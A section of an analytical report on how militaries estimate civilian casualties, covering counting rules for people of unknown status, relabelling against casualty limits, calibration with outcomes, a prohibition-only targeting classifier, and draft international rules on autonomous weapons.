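### Three ways to count the same ten people

Suppose a bomb aimed at an enemy commander would hit ten other people. Four are known fighters, one is a child, and five are men whose status is unknown. A well-calibrated classifier gives each of the five men a 0.6 probability of being a combatant. The local officer may approve strikes expected to hurt up to four civilians.

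With a cut-off score of 0.5, all five men count as combatants, so the estimate is one, for the child. The table compares this with three other counting rules. Its last column gives the estimate if someone raises the five men's scores to 0.9 without new evidence.

| Counting rule | Estimate | Result with a limit of 4 | Estimate if the five scores rise to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from a cut-off of 0.5 | 1 | Within the limit | 1 |
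| Anyone of unknown status (below 0.9) is a civilian | 6 | Needs higher approval | 1 |
| Sum of each person's probability of being a civilian | 3 | Within the limit | 1.5 |
| Everyone the bomb would hit | 10 | Needs higher approval | 10 |

Counting people of unknown status as civilians reverses the default for military-aged males and follows the same principle as the legal presumption. However, it overstates the number of civilians. Here it gives six when the expected number is three, so a higher officer has to review a strike that would on average stay within the limit. An enemy whose fighters wear no uniform would benefit from many such delays. The rule also doesn't help when troops are confident but wrong. At Barisha, troops did not record the men in the van as unknown, because they thought the van was hostile. Someone also still has to decide how much doubt makes a person "unknown", so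 staff could lower the estimate by accepting weaker evidence that people are fighters.

Summing the probabilities, as in the model in the previous section, makes the cut-off score irrelevant, because each of the five men adds 0.4 to the total whatever the cut-off. But the total is only as accurate as the scores, and analysts working without software may have no good basis for choosing 0.6 over 0.8. Anyone who wants a lower count can also change the scores instead of the labels.

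The sum also does not reflect whether the five men's statuses are independent, which affects the risk of exceeding the limit. The chance that the bomb hits more than four civilians is about 9 per cent if their statuses are independent and 40 per cent if the men are either all fighters or all civilians. A commander could add a second condition, such as no more than a 10 per cent chance of exceeding the limit, which this strike would meet only if the statuses were independent.

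Summing the probabilities is sometimes the stricter rule. If a bomb would hit 100 men who each have a 0.95 probability of being combatants, none of them counts as unknown, but their probabilities of being civilians add up to five, so the strike needs higher approval.

Of the three, only a limit on all expected deaths is unaffected by changes in people's status. It would also cover the occupants of a building that planners class as wholly military, whom the 2015 US method leaves off the worksheet, but it would still leave out people whom nobody saw. But the law allows armies to kill enemy fighters, and a limit of four would send almost every attack on a barracks to a higher headquarters. Raising the limit to 12 would let the local officer approve the strike on these ten people, but also one that kills ten children. A high total is therefore more useful as a reason to check the labels than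 as a replacement for a civilian limit.

None of these counting rules deals with an inflated rank for the target or a self-defence label on the strike.

### Who assigns the labels, and when they can change

A separate body could decide the status of people and buildings and the rank of targets, so that the staff who want a strike approved do not also choose the categories. This reduces the motive to relabel. But a separate opinion has little effect if the strike team can set it aside, as happened to the reports of a child in Uruzgan and in the 2017 sedan case. The body's label would therefore have to stand until the body itself changed it.

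A body separate from the planners would need time and trained staff at all hours. It would also repeat any error in the information it shares with them, such as an outdated database entry for a school.

A correct label may also fail to reach the people who need it. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) discusses the 2015 US attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan and several attacks on hospitals in Yemen by the Saudi-led coalition. The hospitals had reported their locations and were on no-strike lists. Checking a list suits planned strikes better than urgent ones, and most of the attacks in Yemen were on targets chosen at short notice, while the US strike was in defence of troops on the ground.

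Fixing the categories and cut-off scores before an operation would stop staff from adjusting them for one attractive target. According to Peter Gersten, Central Command set casualty numbers in advance to end arguments during a strike. A force could do the same for categories by writing down what evidence makes someone a fighter and how to record a person who might be a child. However, a fixed classifier becomes outdated. One compromise would be to allow changes only after a new test, and only if they apply to every later strike rather than a single one. Fixing a category in advance also would not correct one that was wrong from the start.

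Fixed categories still allow some relabelling, such as giving a target a new rank or a building a new function. A review of late changes would catch some of this. If a category changed after the first estimate, someone outside the team would have to see the new information that justified the change. Suppose a command proposes 400 strikes, 100 of which are over the limit at first, and staff then change a category in 20 of those 100 and in 15 of the other 300. The reviewer would have 35 changes to check instead of 400 strikes. Staff would have changed a category in 20 per cent of the strikes that were over the limit and 5 per cent of the rest, which would be a reason to look more closely at the command.

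Such a gap could have an innocent cause, because staff examine a strike more carefully when it is over the limit and so find more genuine errors. But careful checking should find errors in both directions, including civilians whom the first estimate missed. If nearly all 20 changes lowered the estimate, this explanation would be less convincing.

Reviewing reclassifications takes time, which is a problem when a target is about to leave, and it may discourage staff from making honest corrections. Planners who know the rule could also avoid review by choosing a category that helps them meet the limit before the first estimate. For strikes in self-defence, the review would have to come afterwards, since troops under fire can't wait for it.

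### Checking estimates against outcomes

An army can adopt any of these rules and still badly misestimate casualties. To calibrate its method, it has to compare predicted casualties with actual ones and correct for the difference. Larry Lewis, the former Pentagon adviser, co-wrote a 2018 study which found that the US estimation process "has never been calibrated with real world data". A 2010 study for the Joint Staff, which he also co-wrote, had already called for such a check. In January 2021, he told Defense Daily that there was a "systematic problem" with strikes on buildings, which caused civilian casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes.

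Lewis's case allows that some estimates may be too high. The 2018 study argued that calibration might reveal situations where the method overestimates civilian casualties, and that correcting this would give commanders more freedom to act.

Suppose planners predict two civilian casualties in each of 100 strikes. Investigators visit a random sample of 20 sites and find 70 civilian casualties, or 3.5 per strike. Planners should then multiply similar estimates by 1.75. Under a limit of three, these strikes should have gone to a higher officer. If the investigators find 20 casualties instead, the estimates are twice as high as they should be.

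Investigators could also find out which part of an estimate went wrong by splitting it up:

Civilian casualties = people present × share hurt × share of those hurt who are civilians

Suppose planners expected a strike on a house to hurt four of the eight people inside, one of them a civilian. Investigators find that eight people were there and four were hurt, but that three of the four were civilians. The headcount and the weapon data were right, so the whole error lies in people's status. That would be good evidence that a category lowered the estimate, but not that anyone knew it did.

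Comparing estimated with actual civilian casualties works only if investigators establish each person's status for themselves instead of accepting the planners' labels. The selection effect described in the previous section also complicates the comparison, because it makes even a method that is right on average seem to underestimate casualties. A correction based on completed strikes suits other strikes whose estimates fall within the limit, but it would be too large for those whose estimates exceed it.

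Marc Garlasco, the former Pentagon targeting chief, questioned how the department knows its models "are any good". He said that in more than 20 years of work on the subject he had not seen it reconcile predicted deaths with actual ones. He told Defense Daily that the NATO-led force in Afghanistan had investigated on the ground until 2015.

Mike Howard, a Pentagon spokesman, replied that it is "generally not practical" to produce statistics isolating the effectiveness of one tool, in this case the software that helps analysts make estimates, because so many factors affect civilian casualties. Lewis strongly disagreed, and said that such statistics were practical, and necessary because predicted and actual harm differed.

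Howard's objection has some force against studies of whether a program reduces casualties, because researchers would have to compare strikes planned with it and similar strikes planned without it. But checking calibration requires only the prediction and the outcome for each strike, so his objection does not explain why the Pentagon could not compare the two.

Learning the outcome of a strike is harder, because aerial video misses many deaths and, as McNerney and colleagues also found, intelligence staff concentrate on the enemy. Garlasco answered that he had investigated air strikes in hostile areas for the United Nations, and that if the UN could do this, the Pentagon could too. Investigating only a random sample of strikes would limit the number of dangerous visits. Lewis blamed the lack of progress on the department's priorities, saying that nobody there was responsible for promoting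 this work and that it had no dedicated funding.

Calibration is also impossible when planners make no estimate. The general who approved the March 2017 al-Jadidah strike in Mosul said that planners had not made even an informal estimate just beforehand. Two snipers were threatening Iraqi troops within 65 metres of the building, and earlier surveillance had suggested that few civilians were there. The officer who directed strikes said his team usually reserved its low-collateral bombs for protected buildings such as schools, mosques and hospitals. A building's category could therefore affect which weapon planners chose, as well as how many people they counted.

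### The dispute over numerical limits

When the Pentagon explained why it had dropped the non-combatant casualty cut-off value (NCV) in 2018, it gave no figures to show that such values were ineffective. It may have relied on commanders' experience, but because it did not compare predicted casualties with actual ones, it would have had trouble measuring whether a limit on predicted casualties saved lives.

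Gersten, who had used the limits, told Defense Daily that a number fixed in advance cannot allow for the confusion and speed of combat. Commanders train throughout their careers to make these decisions and answer for them. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, objected mainly to a limit of zero, which he said goes far beyond what the law requires. He argued that if the law itself forbade every attack certain to kill civilians, enemies would have a reason to surround themselves with civilians. That argument is weaker against a limit that only sends the decision to a more senior officer, because the attack can still go ahead.

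Sarah Holewinski, by contrast, wanted to keep the NCV or something like it because it forced discussion of civilian casualties. Chris Woods, then head of Airwars, thought people who fight from the air are too far removed from the population below and need a check. He believed lower values protected civilians but offered no data for this in the article, and commanders may set low values where the fighting is lighter and fewer civilians would die anyway.

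Woods said he might have been more relaxed about losing the limits if the military had calibrated its estimates and learned from its errors. Garlasco, by contrast, argued that a limit on predicted casualties serves little purpose if nobody can trust the prediction. He believed the US military had moved on to something better, a cycle of training, planning, investigation and learning to reduce civilian harm. The Pentagon has since cut most of the staff who did that work, so that alternative is much weaker than when he spoke.

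Relabelling adds to the case against casualty limits, because a limit gives staff a reason to change a person's category. Abolishing the limit would remove that reason, but people would still be miscategorised. A commander who believes that five farmhands are guards will leave them out of the proportionality judgement whether or not a limit applies. Investigators would also lose a useful clue, because they could no longer look for labels that changed just after an estimate exceeded the limit.

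Changing what the limit counts would deal with more of the problem. For the ten people near the commander, the approving officer could see three figures: one known civilian, five people of unknown status and ten in all. The limit could apply to the first two figures together, and a high total could require someone to check the labels. A senior officer could still approve the strike, which would preserve the judgement Gersten wanted. The change would not address his complaint about speed, because someone would have to make that decision.

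### Using a classifier only to forbid attacks

Software could also make targeting more cautious. Devitt, Lewis and others describe two designs for a weapon with ethical rules built in. "MaxAI" would identify both what the weapon may attack and what it may not. "MinAI" would identify only what it may not attack, such as a hospital or a person who is surrendering, so it could be used to block a strike but never to justify one.

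Devitt and colleagues classify the possible errors by what the operator and the machine each perceive. The table condenses their eight cases into four rows.

| Operator perceives | Machine perceives | If the object is protected | If it is a lawful target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected | Protected | Spared | Attack wrongly called off |
| Protected | Not protected | Spared | Attack wrongly called off |
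| Not protected | Protected | Spared | Attack wrongly called off |
| Not protected | Not protected | Attacked by mistake | Attack goes ahead |

A protected object is in danger only if both the operator and the machine fail to recognise it. Suppose operators fail to recognise 10 per cent of protected objects, the machine fails to recognise 20 per cent, and their errors are independent. Both would fail to recognise 2 per cent, so the attackers would hit 20 of every 1,000 protected objects they considered attacking, instead of the 100 they would hit with operators alone.

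Calling off an attack whenever either the operators or the machine classify the target as protected causes more false alarms. If operators mistake 5 per cent of lawful targets for protected ones and the machine independently mistakes 10 per cent, 14.5 per cent of lawful attacks are called off. Some of those targets may go on to kill soldiers or civilians.

The benefit shrinks if the operator and the machine make the same mistakes. Devitt and colleagues point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may not see a coloured red cross or crescent, and software given the same image would miss it too. People may also check less carefully because they trust the machine. In the example, if the operators' miss rate rose from 10 to 50 per cent, the combined rate would return to 10 per cent, so adding the machine would have saved nobody. Devitt and colleagues describe the software as a safety net that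 takes nothing away from what a person would do, but this is true only if people stay as careful as before.

This design would limit relabelling because the software has no "combatant" label for a planner to seek. A planner could still resubmit images until a "protected" warning disappeared, so a warning should stay in force until a person outside the strike team clears it. The design's main weakness is that it handles visible signs most easily. Devitt and colleagues show software recognising red crosses on tents and trucks and, in trials, a white flag and raised hands. The person whose status planners most often dispute, a man standing in the street in ordinary clothes, displays none of these signs.

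Enemies could also exploit the warnings by painting a red cross on a tank. Devitt and colleagues suggest that software should also recognise the tank's outline and check the symbol against the reported locations of aid vehicles. They also propose new legal restrictions on deceiving such systems.

### What the rules on autonomous weapons cover

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must stay within the time, area and other constraints that commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further instructions. The directive sets no limit on civilian casualties and no default status for people the weapon cannot classify.

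A group of government experts in Geneva has been working on possible international rules under a treaty on conventional weapons. Its December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would have states restrict the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out by itself. The draft has no casualty limit, but a cap on the number of attacks, combined with a limit per strike, would also limit the total number of civilians put at risk. With ten attacks and a limit of two civilians in each, the weapon could put at most 20 civilians at risk by its own estimates.

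Two other measures in the draft come close to fixing categories in advance. Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. They should also review later modifications that significantly affect how it identifies targets. If a cut-off score counts as a mission parameter, the weapon could not lower it without human intervention, but a commander still could. The draft also does not address a system that keeps the same settings but repeatedly requests new images of the same person.

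The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), it describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operator. This definition is looser than the one in earlier drafts, which described a single integrated system. Read literally, the new definition might include a separate program that classifies people, if that program can feed its results to a weapon that fires by itself. It would not cover a process in which a person orders each strike, which is how US officials describe the use of Maven.

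Whether the experts count a system as autonomous depends largely on who or what classifies its targets. In a United Nations transcript of the session, the chair distinguishes between a specific group that personnel have picked out, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets. A system that decides which objects belong to the class still counts as autonomous. Türkiye stated for the record its view that the text creates no new legal obligations and does not require constant human control.

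The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) supports the July draft as a basis for negotiations but objects that it does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. It also objects to the removal of a rule that would have restricted these weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A bus carrying soldiers may become a civilian object again before the strike, which is much less likely for a tank.

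The two rules would leave much less room for relabelling targets, because no attack would depend on a weapon classifying a man as a fighter. But someone would still have to classify the people near a targeted tank to estimate civilian casualties.

States did not agree in November to negotiate binding rules. Most had supported talks on a binding agreement by 2028, but Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" (Løvold 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). The states settled on a plan to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is undecided. The 128 countries will continue talking until 2028 (Stanciuc 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*), and any one of them can block a result.
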